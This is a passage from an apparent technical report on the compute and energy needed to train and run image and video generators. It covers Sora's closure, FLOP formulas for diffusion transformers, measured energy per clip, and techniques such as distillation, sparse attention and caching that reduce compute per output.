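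Sora was also losing users. Its active users fell from around a million to fewer than 500,000, and it cost about $1 million a day, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in 80 Level's *Sora Was Reportedly Costing OpenAI $1 Million Per Day*. *After the Wave* (Xin, Zhang and Liang, 2026), an analysis from Fudan University, cites a much higher Forbes estimate of more than $5 billion in costs since launch, against revenue of about $2.1 million. That is about $11 million a day if the count starts in December 2024, when ordinary subscribers first got access, or more than $20 million a day if it starts with the app's launch in September 2025. The two estimates must cover different costs or periods, or one of them is badly wrong. By either estimate, revenue covered only a tiny part of Sora's costs.

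The cost of training played a part too. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora's team proposed a new model to generate videos inside ChatGPT, and that OpenAI's managers decided it was too expensive. At 2026 prices, the chip time for one successful run of 10^25 FLOP costs $14 million to $31 million, which is two weeks to a month of Sora's running costs on the lower estimate. Failed runs, data and salaries would add to that, and the proposed model may have been much larger. Still, the training run alone probably did not make video unaffordable. The larger problem was that every clip cost money to generate and few people paid for it, while the same chips could earn more from coding tools.

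This makes Sora's closure weak evidence that larger training runs no longer produce better videos. It does show that better videos do not guarantee the income to pay for the next run. When OpenAI announced the closure, the best version of Sora ranked 19th on one text-to-video leaderboard, behind models from ByteDance, Kuaishou, xAI and Google, so OpenAI would have had to spend heavily just to catch up.

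### Rivals and simulated worlds

OpenAI's competitors had better reasons to continue. In April 2026, Xin and colleagues pointed out that Google designs its own chips, which lowers its costs, and offers its Veo models inside the Gemini chatbot. ByteDance can distribute videos from its Seedance models through TikTok, and Runway sells to professional film and video editors. These companies can justify a video model by what it adds to another product, so the model does not have to make a profit by itself. Kuaishou's Kling offered free use and longer clips than Sora.

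These companies could be improving their models with better data and more efficient methods rather than larger training runs, but they don't publish enough for outsiders to tell. They also face some of the same obstacles. ByteDance suspended the planned worldwide release of Seedance 2.0 after copyright disputes with Hollywood studios and streaming services.

"World models", which predict how a scene will change in response to actions, may create a different market. A robot could practise in one before trying a task in a real kitchen. OpenAI kept Sora's researchers and assigned them to this work, and Runway's GWM-1 generates video in real time and responds to camera movements and robot commands. Unlike someone making a short clip for fun, a robotics company might pay for a model that gets physical details right, and the Rubik's Cube experiment suggests such accuracy takes a lot of compute.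 When Guo and colleagues extended their curves towards 98% accuracy, the compute required rose steeply, though their two ways of drawing the curve gave very different totals.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called modelling the world by generating pixels "a terrible idea". A simulator has to predict where the cup will land, but most of a video model's computation goes into details like the texture of the table. The same experiment partly supports this view. A network with only 2.8 million parameters learned to predict the cube's colours almost perfectly when it worked with the colours directly instead of generating video. Guo and colleagues also gave a small video model extra training on the positions of the colours, which raised its accuracy from 31% to 67% with the same number of videos. Robotics may give companies a new reason to train large video models, but engineers could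 find that a much smaller model with the right information is enough.

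## What one image or clip takes to generate, and what pushes it up

A large image model needs roughly 3 × 10^15 FLOP to make one picture. An open video model like Alibaba's Wan needs more than 200 times as much for a five-second clip. Compute per output rises steeply as clips get longer and sharper, and it also rises when a system makes several attempts and keeps the best one.

### A formula for one output

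A diffusion transformer does the same calculation in every pass, so its compute per output is the number of passes times the compute of one pass:

compute per output = steps × passes per step × (2NT + 4LdT²)

N is the number of parameters, T the number of tokens, L the number of layers and d the network's width (how many numbers represent each token).

The first term, 2NT, is the usual two operations per parameter for each token, so it doubles when the number of tokens does.

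The second term is the work of comparing tokens. To compare two of them, a layer multiplies two lists of d numbers pair by pair and adds up the products, which takes about 2d operations. Each of the T tokens has to be compared with all T tokens, so there are T² pairs and 2dT² operations. The layer then uses the resulting scores to mix information from every token into every other, which takes another 2dT². Over L layers, that makes 4LdT². Twice as many tokens make four times as many pairs, so this term quadruples. *Wan* gives the same factor of 4 for running the network. (The factor of 12 in the earlier expression for training includes the extra work of adjusting the parameters.)

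The two terms are equal when T = N / (2Ld). For the larger Wan model, which has 14 billion parameters, that is about 34,000 tokens, or roughly a five-second clip at 832 by 480 pixels. Above that size, more of the compute goes into comparisons between tokens than into the parameters.

The formula leaves out the text encoder and the decoder. *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2025) derives a longer version that includes them and finds that they add little to the total.

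### One picture and one clip

FLUX.1, an image model that the German company Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, has 12 billion parameters, 57 layers and a width of 3,072. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 4,096 tokens. The openly available "dev" version doesn't need a second pass for guidance, so 28 steps take 28 passes:

28 × (2 × 12 × 10^9 × 4,096 + 4 × 57 × 3,072 × 4,096²)
= 28 × (9.8 × 10^13 + 1.2 × 10^13) ≈ 3.1 × 10^15 FLOP

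This estimate is somewhat too high because the formula assumes that every token passes through every parameter. The network mixes "double stream" and "single stream" blocks, and text and image tokens have separate parameters in the double-stream ones (*FLUX.1 Kontext*, 2025). Counting only the parameters that each token uses gives about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, or five seconds on an H100 at 40% utilisation. *FLUX.1 Kontext* reports three to five seconds per picture for its own model, a later one in the series. At the original, higher estimate, about 32 million pictures take as much compute as a training run of 10^23 FLOP.

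For video, take a five-second clip from the larger Wan model at 1,280 by 720 pixels and 16 frames a second, which has 81 frames and 75,600 tokens. The network has 40 layers and a width of 5,120, and generation typically takes about 50 steps with two passes each:

50 × 2 × (2 × 14 × 10^9 × 75,600 + 4 × 40 × 5,120 × 75,600²)
= 100 × (2.1 × 10^15 + 4.7 × 10^15) ≈ 6.8 × 10^17 FLOP

Generating about 150,000 such clips takes as much compute as a training run of 10^23 FLOP, and generating about 15 million takes as much as a run of 10^25 FLOP. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) collects figures disclosed by video companies, and those for Kuaishou's Kling came to about 360 million videos a year. If each video took as much compute as the Wan clip, Kling would use 10^25 FLOP every 15 days.

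### Measured time and energy

Delavande and colleagues ran seven open video models on a single H100. They used 50 prompts for each model and repeated every measurement five times after two warm-up runs. The table shows averages at each model's default settings.

| Model | Steps | Pixels | Frames | Time | Energy used by the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 4 | 512 × 512 | 16 | 0.7 seconds | 0.1 Wh |
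| LTX-Video | 40 | 704 × 512 | 121 | 10 seconds | 3.2 Wh |
| CogVideoX, 2 billion parameters | 50 | 720 × 480 | 49 | 51 seconds | 8.3 Wh |
| CogVideoX, 5 billion parameters | 50 | 720 × 480 | 49 | 2 minutes | 21.6 Wh |
| Mochi 1 | 64 | 848 × 480 | 84 | 4 minutes | 44.7 Wh |
| Wan, 1.3 billion parameters | 50 | 1,280 × 720 | 81 | 7 minutes | 78.8 Wh |
| Wan, 14 billion parameters | 50 | 1,280 × 720 | 81 | 31 minutes | 359.7 Wh |

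The last row has the same settings as the worked example. Dividing 6.8 × 10^17 FLOP by the measured 1,875 seconds gives 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which is 37% of the chip's peak. That is a normal utilisation, so the formula fits the measurement well. The host computer's processor and memory used another 55 Wh, for a total of about 415 Wh. The H100 drew close to its 700-watt maximum throughout, so energy was almost proportional to time.

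Delavande and colleagues also tested how time and energy grow, using the smaller Wan model. They varied the picture size from 256 by 256 to 3,520 by 1,980 pixels, the clip length from 4 to 100 frames, and the number of steps from 1 to 200. Time and energy rose in proportion to the number of steps, within 2% of the prediction. They rose roughly with the square of picture size and of clip length, as the formula implies, and the predicted times were off by an average of 14% for picture size and 10.5% for clip length.

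The 45.6% utilisation estimate is probably too high. It is based on a smaller Wan model with 32 layers and a width of 2,048, which would imply about 2.1 billion parameters, but the released model has 30 layers and a width of 1,536. With those numbers, the compute per clip falls to about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP and utilisation to around 31%, though the shape of the curves hardly changes.

A second study, *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) from the University of Michigan, used software designed for serving many users and looked for the settings that needed the least energy. On Nvidia's B200, one video took between 7 and 322 Wh (26 kilojoules to 1.16 megajoules). The highest figure was for Tencent's HunyuanVideo, which makes 129 frames at 720p. The larger Wan model used a quarter as much, about 80 Wh, because it ran at only 832 by 480 pixels. According to the formula, a Wan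 clip of that size takes 26% as much compute as the 720p clip that used 359.7 Wh, which implies 95 Wh. The two studies therefore agree fairly closely, even though they used different chips and software.

*Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review, cites MIT Technology Review for a much higher and widely quoted figure of 3.4 megajoules, or about 940 Wh, for a five-second clip from CogVideoX. That is almost three times the energy used by the most demanding model that Chung and colleagues tested, and their tests included a recent version of CogVideoX. Less efficient software or a larger clip could explain the difference. The figure is a poor guide to how much energy a video service uses.

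Newer chips have not much reduced the energy needed to generate an image or video. Chung and colleagues found that, under the same time limit, the B200 used a median of 15% less energy than the older H100 for images and only 4% less for video.

### Resolution, length and frame rate

Higher resolution, longer clips and more frames per second all add tokens. The next table applies the formula to the larger Wan model, with 50 steps and two passes per step.

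| Clip | Tokens | Compute | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, 1,280 × 720, 16 frames a second | 75,600 | 6.8 × 10^17 FLOP | 1 |
| The same at 832 × 480 | 32,760 | 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP | 0.26 |
| The same at 24 frames a second | 113,400 | 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP | 2.0 |
| The same for 10 seconds | 151,200 | 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP | 3.4 |
| The same at 1,920 × 1,080 | 170,100 | 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP | 4.2 |
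| 10 seconds, 1,920 × 1,080, 24 frames a second | 510,300 | 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP | 33 |

Doubling the clip's length multiplies compute by 3.4 rather than 4 because the first term only doubles. The factor approaches 4 as clips get larger. The three changes in the last row are all modest by the standards of ordinary video, but together they would increase generation time on one H100 from half an hour to about 17 hours. No company would serve clips that way, so in practice developers who want such clips have to avoid comparing every token with every other token.

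Compute rises less steeply with resolution for images than for video. With FLUX.1, going from 1,024 by 1,024 to 2,048 by 2,048 pixels quadruples the number of tokens and raises the FLOP per image about 5.3-fold.

Resolution and the number of steps can matter more than the size of the network. In the Michigan measurements, a 5-billion-parameter version of CogVideoX used more energy than the 14-billion-parameter Wan model, largely because its frames had more than twice as many pixels. Among image models, energy per picture varied 20-fold. Hunyuan-DiT, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion, mainly because it took 50 steps instead of 28.

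### Sound and larger networks

Some newer video models, including Google's Veo 3, also generate sound. Neither Delavande and colleagues nor Coignion and colleagues included it, so there is no measurement of the compute it adds. The addition is probably small if the same network generates both picture and sound. For example, if a five-second soundtrack added 1,000 tokens to the Wan clip's 75,600, compute would rise by about 2%. A separate network for sound would add its own passes, but it would process far fewer tokens than the picture network.

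Enlarging the network raises compute more predictably. FLUX.2, released in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters, compared with 12 billion for FLUX.1, according to the updated version of *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). With the same number of tokens and passes, the first term grows 2.7-fold. FLUX.2 also uses a language model with 24 billion parameters to read the prompt, but this adds about 1% if it runs once on a prompt of a few hundred tokens. The same series includes versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters, so the largest model in a family may not generate most of its images.

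For video, energy grows more slowly than the number of parameters. The larger Wan model has about eleven times as many parameters as the smaller one but used only 4.6 times as much energy to generate the same clip. Most of the computation in both models is comparing tokens with each other, and the amount depends on the number of layers and the width of the model.

### Planning and revising

Many systems do some work before the first denoising step. Wan's developers use a language model to rewrite short prompts so that they resemble the long, detailed captions in the training data. Generating a rewritten prompt of a few hundred words takes very little compute.

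A model that reasons at length before drawing can use much more compute. If a language model has 100 billion active parameters, a plan of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, about 6% of the compute for a FLUX.1 picture. A plan of 10,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP, about two-thirds as much as the picture. Even the longer plan takes only 0.3% of the compute for a Wan clip.

Revising an image takes more compute because each new version may need a full set of denoising steps. A system that generates an image, has another model list its faults and then generates it twice more uses three times the compute of a single generation, plus the compute for the criticism. Reflect-DiT, one of the methods in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), improves images through this kind of critique and revision.

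### Generating many candidates

The simplest way to use more compute on a picture is to add denoising steps, but the gains usually flatten after a few dozen. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma et al., 2025) tests searching for better starting noise instead. The same prompt gives a different picture for each random start, and some pictures are better than others. A search generates pictures from several starts, scores them with a separate program called a verifier, and keeps the best. The verifier can be a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer. In the paper's experiments, more search substantially improved the images without changing the generator's parameters.

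Generating eight complete FLUX.1 pictures to choose from takes about 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP, plus a little for scoring them. Dropping weak candidates early takes less compute. If all eight run for the first 7 of 28 steps and only the best one continues, the search takes 77 passes through the model instead of 224. A single picture takes 28 passes, so this search uses 2.75 times as many.

A half-finished picture is noisy, so it is hard to tell early which candidate will turn out best. *TTS-VAR* (2025) describes how Oshima and colleagues ran a few quick denoising steps on each candidate to give the verifier a clearer preview. Other methods in the survey copy promising candidates partway through and discard the rest, or make small changes to the noise along the way. In autoregressive image generators, ScalingAR drops candidates when the model's predictions become too uncertain.

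All of these methods depend on the verifier. If it scores saturated colours above correct hands, a longer search produces more saturated colours. This limits how much a company can improve its images by searching longer, whereas a better-trained generator doesn't need a verifier for every request.

Little public information exists on how many commercial services search automatically, but their customers do it by hand. According to *AI Video Goes Mainstream*, the studio Genre.ai generated 300 to 400 clips for an advertisement for the betting company Kalshi and kept 15, which is 20 to 27 clips generated for each one used.

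The makers of Coca-Cola's one-minute 2025 holiday advertisement said it took 70,000 clips, according to the Carbon Trust's *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026). If each clip took as much compute as the Wan example, the advertisement used about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly half of the EU's lower training threshold. One published estimate put its electricity use at 70 MWh, or 1,000 Wh per clip. The Carbon Trust showed that other reasonable assumptions, including 90 Wh per clip, would put the advertisement's emissions at about a tenth of the published estimate. At the 359.7 Wh per clip measured for the larger Wan model, the advertisement would have used about 25 MWh.

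### What services use, and a projection to 2030

Commercial services probably use much less compute per clip than Wan does at its default settings. Coignion and colleagues cite Jegham and colleagues' figure of 102.1 Wh for an eight-second 720p clip from ByteDance's Seedance 1.5, less than a third of what the larger Wan model used for five seconds. Coignion's group used this figure to adjust a formula fitted to the smaller Wan model, then applied the adjusted formula to the mix of lengths and resolutions in Sora's public feed. The result was an average of 24.4 Wh per clip in 2026, or 125 seconds on an H100.

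At 40% utilisation, 125 seconds of computation is about 5 × 10^16 FLOP. Matching a training run of 10^25 FLOP would then take about 200 million clips rather than 15 million, and Kling would need about seven months rather than 15 days to generate them. Averages for individual services could differ a lot, because the energy data come from one commercial model and the mix of clips from one platform.

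Coignion and colleagues estimate that video services make 6.2 to 9.5 billion clips a year and used 724 GWh of electricity in 2026, about two-thirds of it for generating clips and one-third for training. The training share is very uncertain because it is based on a few small open models and an assumed 20 to 40 training runs a year.

They also projected the energy per clip to 2030. In their main scenario, the average clip gets sharper and lengthens from 6.5 to 10.5 seconds, which alone would raise the energy per clip 20.9-fold. Newer chips and software that improves by about 10% a year limit the increase to 8.8-fold, bringing the energy per clip to 214 Wh.

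The increase follows from assumptions about what customers will want, and Coignion and colleagues acknowledge that their rate of software improvement is arbitrary. They also assume that the network stays the same size, so a larger one would raise the result. If length and resolution stay at their 2026 levels, the same improvements in chips and software cut the average to 10.2 Wh.

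## How the compute of one image or clip is cut

Developers have cut the compute for a five-second clip from Alibaba's Wan almost 90-fold with little visible loss of quality, mainly by replacing 100 passes through the network with three. They can also use fewer tokens, compare fewer pairs of tokens, reuse earlier results or shrink the network. Lower numerical precision makes generation faster but barely changes the number of operations. The compute needed for an output of a given quality is clearly falling. It is uncertain whether the best available products use less compute per output, because their developers also make the networks larger and the clips sharper and longer.

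### Better solvers

The number of steps multiplies everything else in the formula for compute per output. The direction v, which leads from picture to noise, keeps changing along the way, but the simplest solver (the program that calculates each step) treats it as constant within a step, so long steps go astray. A better one also looks at the previous estimate to predict how v is changing:

x_(t−Δ) = x_t − Δ · (1.5 · v_t − 0.5 · v_(t+Δ))

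The program already has the earlier estimate, v_(t+Δ), so the correction needs no extra pass. Widely used solvers are more elaborate versions of this idea.

Early diffusion models took 1,000 steps to make an image. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects results for several solvers on a model that makes 256-by-256-pixel images. An older solver had an FID (a measure of image quality, where lower is better) of 24.5 after 10 evaluations of the network and 8.4 after 30. A newer one had an FID of 4.8 after 10 and 5.0 after 30, so the extra evaluations did not improve its images by this measure.

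Solvers take almost no work to adopt because they leave the network unchanged. They stop helping at around four steps, because there are too few estimates of the direction to work out how it is changing. To use fewer steps, developers have to train the network to take long ones.

### Distillation into a few steps

In progressive distillation, a student network learns to do in one step what its teacher does in two. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round. *Accelerating Inference in Diffusion and Flow-Matching Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates very small images and started at 8,192 steps. Its FID, an image-quality measure where lower is better, was 2.57 at eight steps, 3.00 at four, 4.51 at two and 9.12 at one. Most of that increase came from the cut from two steps to one.

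Consistency methods aim for the finished picture directly. Any diffusion model can guess it from a point along the way:

f(x_t, t) = x_t − t · v(x_t, t)

When there is a lot of noise, the guess is a blur. Consistency distillation takes a noisy picture x_t, has the teacher move it one small step to x_(t−Δ), and trains the student until its guesses from both points agree:

f(x_t, t) = f(x_(t−Δ), t − Δ)

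At t = 0, where there is no noise, the student's guess is the picture itself. Training makes its guesses at neighbouring points agree, so the right answer spreads from the clean end to pure noise, and the student can then turn noise into a picture in one step. Consistency training does this without a teacher, getting the two neighbouring points by adding the same noise to a real picture in two slightly different amounts.

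On the same kind of small pictures, a consistency-distilled student had an FID of 3.55 in one step and 2.93 in two, compared with 2.04 for its teacher. Training a student can take very little compute. According to Gao and colleagues, one that makes 768-by-768 pictures in two to four steps took about 32 A100-hours to train, or roughly 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

Distribution matching doesn't ask the student to follow the teacher's path at all. The student makes a picture, and the training program adds noise to it and shows the result to two other networks. One is the teacher, which learned from real pictures. The other is a helper that keeps learning from the student's own pictures. Each estimates the clean picture, and the program changes the student's picture in the direction of the difference:

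change ∝ teacher's estimate − helper's estimate

The teacher's estimate pulls the student towards realistic pictures, and subtracting the helper's estimate pushes it away from pictures it already makes too often. If the helper falls behind the student, the push weakens and the pictures start to look alike. Mao and colleagues work out a simple example with two correct answers, in which the outputs drift to the useless midpoint between them once the push drops below three-quarters of its proper strength.

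Distilled models can also drop the second pass that guidance requires at each step. The developer gives the student model the guidance strength as an input and trains it to produce in one pass the combined estimate that normally takes two. Going from 50 steps with two passes each to four steps with one pass each cuts the number of passes from 100 to 4, so the compute falls 25-fold. The 720p Wan clip would then take about 2.7 × 10^16 FLOP instead of 6.8 × 10^17. FLUX.1 dev already uses one pass per step, so going from 28 steps to four would cut its compute only sevenfold.

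Mao and colleagues give figures for SDXL, an image model that Stability AI released in 2023. The patch score is an FID computed on small crops, so it is more sensitive to fine detail.

| Version of SDXL | Passes | FID | Patch FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original with guidance | 100 | 19.4 | 21.4 |
| Distribution matching (DMD2) | 4 | 19.3 | 20.9 |
| Distribution matching (DMD2) | 1 | 19.0 | 27.0 |
| Consistency distillation (LCM) | 4 | 22.2 | 33.9 |
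| Consistency distillation (LCM) | 1 | 81.6 | 154.4 |

By these scores, the four-pass DMD2 model is as good as the original with one twenty-fifth of the passes. Its one-pass version gets the overall image right but loses detail.

### Lost variety and motion

Distillation can make output worse for users in ways that FID doesn't detect. *Parallel Decoding Distillation for Fast Image and Video Generation* (2026) attributes less varied videos with little motion to distribution matching and adversarial training, in which a second network tries to tell generated videos from reference ones. Its method trains the student to predict several of the teacher's steps in each pass. With four to eight passes, it preserves more of the variation between videos generated from different noise.

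*MobileWan* (2026), which describes a video model for phones, reports the same problem. The model's first distilled version did well on VBench, a set of automatic video scores, with only three steps, but its videos had less motion than the original model's. Switching to DMD2 increased the motion and reduced the number of steps to two.

More training doesn't necessarily help either. The *LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.6 Technical Report* (2026) distilled an avatar model from 50 steps to eight and stopped after 600 training updates because quality then began to decline.

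A company could use a 25-fold saving in compute to generate 25 candidates and keep the best, but this helps less if distillation has made the candidates more alike.

### Fewer tokens

Stronger compression by the autoencoder saves compute in both training and generation. In Wan, each token covers 16 by 16 pixels over four frames. In LTX-Video, a model designed for speed, each token covers eight times as much video, 32 by 32 pixels over eight frames. With that compression, the 720p Wan clip would have about 10,000 tokens instead of 75,600. The first term of the formula, 2NT, would fall about 7.6-fold, and the second, 4LdT², about 57-fold. For a network of Wan's size, each pass would take about one-nineteenth as much compute.

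Heavier compression loses detail. In video, Gao and colleagues say fast motion and fine moving textures are likely to suffer, which a score averaged over single frames can miss. Some of the work also shifts to the decoder, which in LTX-Video does the last of the noise removal. Developers don't always have to train a new generator to use heavier compression. The DC-VideoGen project adapted an existing one to the more compressed format.

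Generators can also use fewer tokens in only the early steps, which settle the layout and don't need full resolution. *Sol-H3* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for MiniMax-H3, an open model with 33 billion parameters that makes video with sound. It replaces 49 steps at 1,344 by 768 pixels with four steps at half the width and height, followed by three at full size. A different model, LTX-2.5, runs the last three steps, so the video differs from the one MiniMax-H3 would make alone.

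### Cheaper comparisons between tokens

Sparse attention leaves out most of the comparisons between tokens and so reduces only the second term of the formula. One common version groups neighbouring tokens into small blocks, averages each block and compares the averages. Each block then makes full comparisons only with the few blocks that scored highest. The saving depends on how much of the compute went into comparisons to begin with:

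| Output | Share of compute spent on comparisons | Total saving if 90% of comparisons are left out |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 picture, 1,024 × 1,024 | 11% | 1.1 times |
| Wan clip, 5 seconds, 1,280 × 720, 16 frames a second | 69% | 2.6 times |
| Wan clip, 10 seconds, 1,920 × 1,080, 24 frames a second | 94% | 6.4 times |

In practice the gain can start later than this. *LVSA* (2026) describes a sparse method that ran no faster than full attention at the clip length used to train the models, but was faster on clips two to six times as long. In tests of two other sparse methods on long clips, *WaveAlign* (2026) found that attention still took 58% to 88% of the generation time.

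Linear attention combines information from all tokens into a summary of fixed size and uses it to update each token, instead of comparing every pair of tokens. Compute then grows in proportion to the number of tokens rather than its square. The fixed size makes it harder to retrieve one exact detail from a distant token, so some models keep full attention in a few layers.

Developers can also limit how much a model keeps from earlier frames when it generates video piece by piece. Without such a limit, each new frame takes longer than the last. *Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion and World Models with Temporal Cache Compression* (2026) reports that attention time stayed constant over 3,000 frames with a limit in place.

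### Reusing results and shrinking the network

Neighbouring denoising steps often produce similar results inside the network, so a program can store some of them and reuse them instead of recalculating, which is called caching. Mao and colleagues compare several versions on Wan with a 50-step schedule. The best two skipped half the evaluations and stayed very close to the original video, scoring 0.039 on a measure of visible difference where 0 means identical. The method in *SenCache* (2026) skipped 58% and scored 0.054. It estimates how much the changes since the last full calculation would affect the network's output, and recalculates when the effect would be large.

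A rule for skipping evaluations can work on one model and fail on another. TeaCache, an older method, scored 0.097 (lower is better) on Wan when it skipped half the evaluations, but 0.59 on CogVideoX when it skipped 56%. SenCache skipped the same number of evaluations on CogVideoX and scored 0.19.

Caching reduces FLOP, but it usually reduces generation time by a smaller factor. Gao and colleagues cite a test on FLUX.1 in which caching cut the FLOP count 4.2-fold but the time only 3.5-fold, from 25.8 to 7.5 seconds.

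Caching also combines badly with distillation. According to *1.x-Distill* (2026), neighbouring steps in a distilled model differ too much for simple reuse of earlier results to be reliable. A 25-fold reduction in compute from distillation and a fourfold reduction from caching therefore don't combine into a hundredfold reduction.

A service can also reuse computation from one customer's request for another's. Gao and colleagues describe NIRVANA, a system that starts a new picture from a partly generated version of an earlier one with a similar prompt. This cut GPU computation by 21% on production requests. The saving depends on how often people ask for similar things, and the new picture may include something from the earlier one that its user didn't request.

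Shrinking the network lowers N and often the number or width of its layers. Researchers cut FLUX.1 to 68% of its parameters by replacing large matrices with products of smaller ones. Its score on GenEval, a benchmark of prompt-following, fell only from 0.647 to 0.645. Gao and colleagues warn that such scores can hide specific failures, such as misspelt signs. A program can also use the large model for some steps and a small one for the others, which made video generation about two to three times faster in one set of tests. *Dynamic-in-Few-Step* (2026) combines distillation with a network whose compute varies from step to step.

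### Lower precision

Image and video models normally run with 16-bit numbers. Quantization stores and multiplies them with 8, 6 or 4 bits, so the chip moves less data and, if it supports the format, does more multiplications per second. The network still does almost the same multiplications.

Gao and colleagues report results for the 5-billion-parameter CogVideoX on an A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. Using 4-bit parameters and 6-bit intermediate results cut the model's storage from 10.4 GB to 2.6 GB and generation time from 259 seconds to 203. Image quality fell from 61.8 to 60.8 on the benchmark used. Another method with the same precision was just as fast but scored only 43.5, so quality depends heavily on how developers convert the model.

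Because these chips draw fairly constant power under load, a 22% shorter run should also use roughly 22% less energy, even though the number of FLOP stays the same.

### Combined results for video

Some systems combine several of these methods without retraining the model. The *Sol Video Inference Engine* (2026) makes three video models about two to three times faster this way. *Sol-Attn* (2026) uses a newer form of sparse attention to make Wan 3.5 times faster and HunyuanVideo 5.1 times faster on a B200.

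Retraining allows much larger gains. A 2025 method called Self Forcing makes video in chunks, each of which depends on the earlier ones. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) explains that the model trains on its own earlier chunks, so the training material has the same imperfections as in real use, and distribution matching then improves the result. Mao and colleagues report that on one H100, Self Forcing raised the speed of the small Wan model from 0.78 to 17 frames a second with the same VBench score (84.3), and cut the wait for the first frame from 103 seconds to 0.7. Working in chunks and storing earlier results also contributed, so distillation accounts for only part of the gain.

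*TurboDiffusion* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) cut Wan to three steps, left out 90% of comparisons and used 8-bit arithmetic. *JetDiffusion* (Wu, Min and colleagues, 2026) also used three steps and left out the same share of comparisons, but used 4-bit arithmetic for most of the work.

| System | Model and output | Chip | Baseline | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self Forcing, 2025 | Wan, 1.3 billion parameters, 832 × 480 | H100 | Original model, 0.78 frames a second | 22 times |
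| TurboDiffusion, December 2025 | Wan, 1.3 billion, 5 seconds at 480p | RTX 5090 | Original model, 184 seconds | 97 times |
| TurboDiffusion, December 2025 | Wan, 14 billion, 5 seconds at 720p | RTX 5090 | Original model, 4,767 seconds | 199 times |
| Sol-H3, September 2026 | MiniMax-H3, 33 billion, 5 seconds with sound | GB200 | Existing serving software, about 138 seconds | 22 times |
| JetDiffusion, November 2026 | Wan, 14 billion, 720p | RTX 5090 | Original model, 50 steps with guidance | 273 times |
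| JetDiffusion, November 2026 | Wan, 14 billion, 720p | GB300 | Original model, 50 steps with guidance | 119 times |

The formula shows how much of this comes from fewer operations. Three single passes with a tenth of the comparisons take:

3 × (2.1 × 10^15 + 0.47 × 10^15) ≈ 7.8 × 10^15 FLOP

That is 88 times less than the original 6.8 × 10^17, leaving aside the small amount of work needed to choose the comparisons. The rest of the speedup comes from faster execution, a factor of about 2.3 for TurboDiffusion and 3.1 for JetDiffusion on the RTX 5090, a gaming card. The increase from 199 times with TurboDiffusion to 273 times with JetDiffusion therefore came from faster execution, not fewer FLOP. On the GB300, a data-centre chip, faster execution contributes a factor of only about 1.4. Wu and colleagues compared their attention software with an older program on the gaming card and a much faster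 one on the GB300, which probably explains much of the difference between the two chips.

Zhang and colleagues' timings leave out text encoding and decoding. If those stages took 1% of the original time and got no faster, a 199-fold speedup of the rest would make the whole process only about 67 times faster. A shorter running time can also mislead if it comes from using more chips. A version of Sol-H3 on eight GB200s makes a five-second clip in 1.4 seconds, but uses 11.5 seconds of chip time in total, while the system on one chip needs 6.2 seconds.

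The evidence on quality is weaker than that on speed. Zhang and colleagues mostly show examples side by side, and they recommend four steps for consistently good results but measured speed with three. Wu and colleagues report VBench scores at least as high as the original's. For the small Wan model, the compressed version scored 82.7 and the original 79.7. The compressed model is probably not better in every way. Its last stage of training likely gives the videos a polish that raises VBench scores, and VBench doesn't measure whether the same prompt still produces varied clips.

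### Whether compute per output is rising or falling

The compute needed per output at a fixed level of quality has fallen fast. Alibaba released Wan in early 2025, and by December TurboDiffusion could make a comparable clip with about 1/88 of the FLOP. Reducing the number of passes can't sustain that pace, because a model that needs three passes can save at most another factor of three by going down to one, and it would probably lose detail. Further savings have to come from stronger compression, smaller networks or still fewer comparisons.

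The best available product keeps changing. FLUX.2 has 2.7 times as many parameters as FLUX.1, and MiniMax-H3 has 2.4 times as many as the large Wan model. A larger network can improve pictures even when it runs only once. In a family of one-pass image models that Mao and colleagues describe, 50% more compute per pass lowered FID from 1.86 to 1.72.

Longer, higher-resolution clips can cancel out even a very large saving. With three passes and a tenth of the comparisons, Wan's network would need about 7.0 × 10^17 FLOP for a 30-second clip at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and 24 frames a second. That is slightly more than the original model needs for five seconds at 720p and 16 frames a second.

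ByteDance has probably made part of the saving already, since Seedance uses much less energy per clip than the original Wan model, but it hasn't published enough to tell how many steps Seedance takes. The 2030 projection by Coignion and colleagues starts from the Seedance figure. It may be far too high if Seedance still uses dozens of steps, but if Seedance already runs in a few, no 25-fold saving is left to offset the longer and sharper clips they expect.

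We can't work out how much compute an image or clip takes from its price alone, because the price also depends on chip rents and on how much money a company is willing to lose to attract users. OpenAI, for example, lost money on Sora.

When each image or clip takes less compute, people probably make more of them, though there is little direct evidence of whether the increase outweighs the saving. Advertising studios, which already discard most of the clips they generate, might make more if each cost less. Some people will also use video in ways that were impractical before. *MonarchRT* (2026) reports real-time generation at 16 frames a second on a gaming card, using a Self Forcing model with about 5% of the usual attention computation. At that speed, video can run continuously while the user steers it, as in a game. Generating an hour of such video with a small model takes up to an hour on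 an H100, about twice as long as the original 14-billion-parameter Wan model needs for one five-second clip.

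## Which compute counts when a generator is built on or inside another model

Developers rarely build an image or video generator entirely from scratch. They may use an existing language model to process prompts, use another model to generate captions, or distil a fast generator from a slow one. Each of these models took compute to train, so how a generator is regulated can depend on which compute its developer must count. Some generators are part of a large language model, whose training on text alone may exceed 10^25 FLOP.

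### What the total includes

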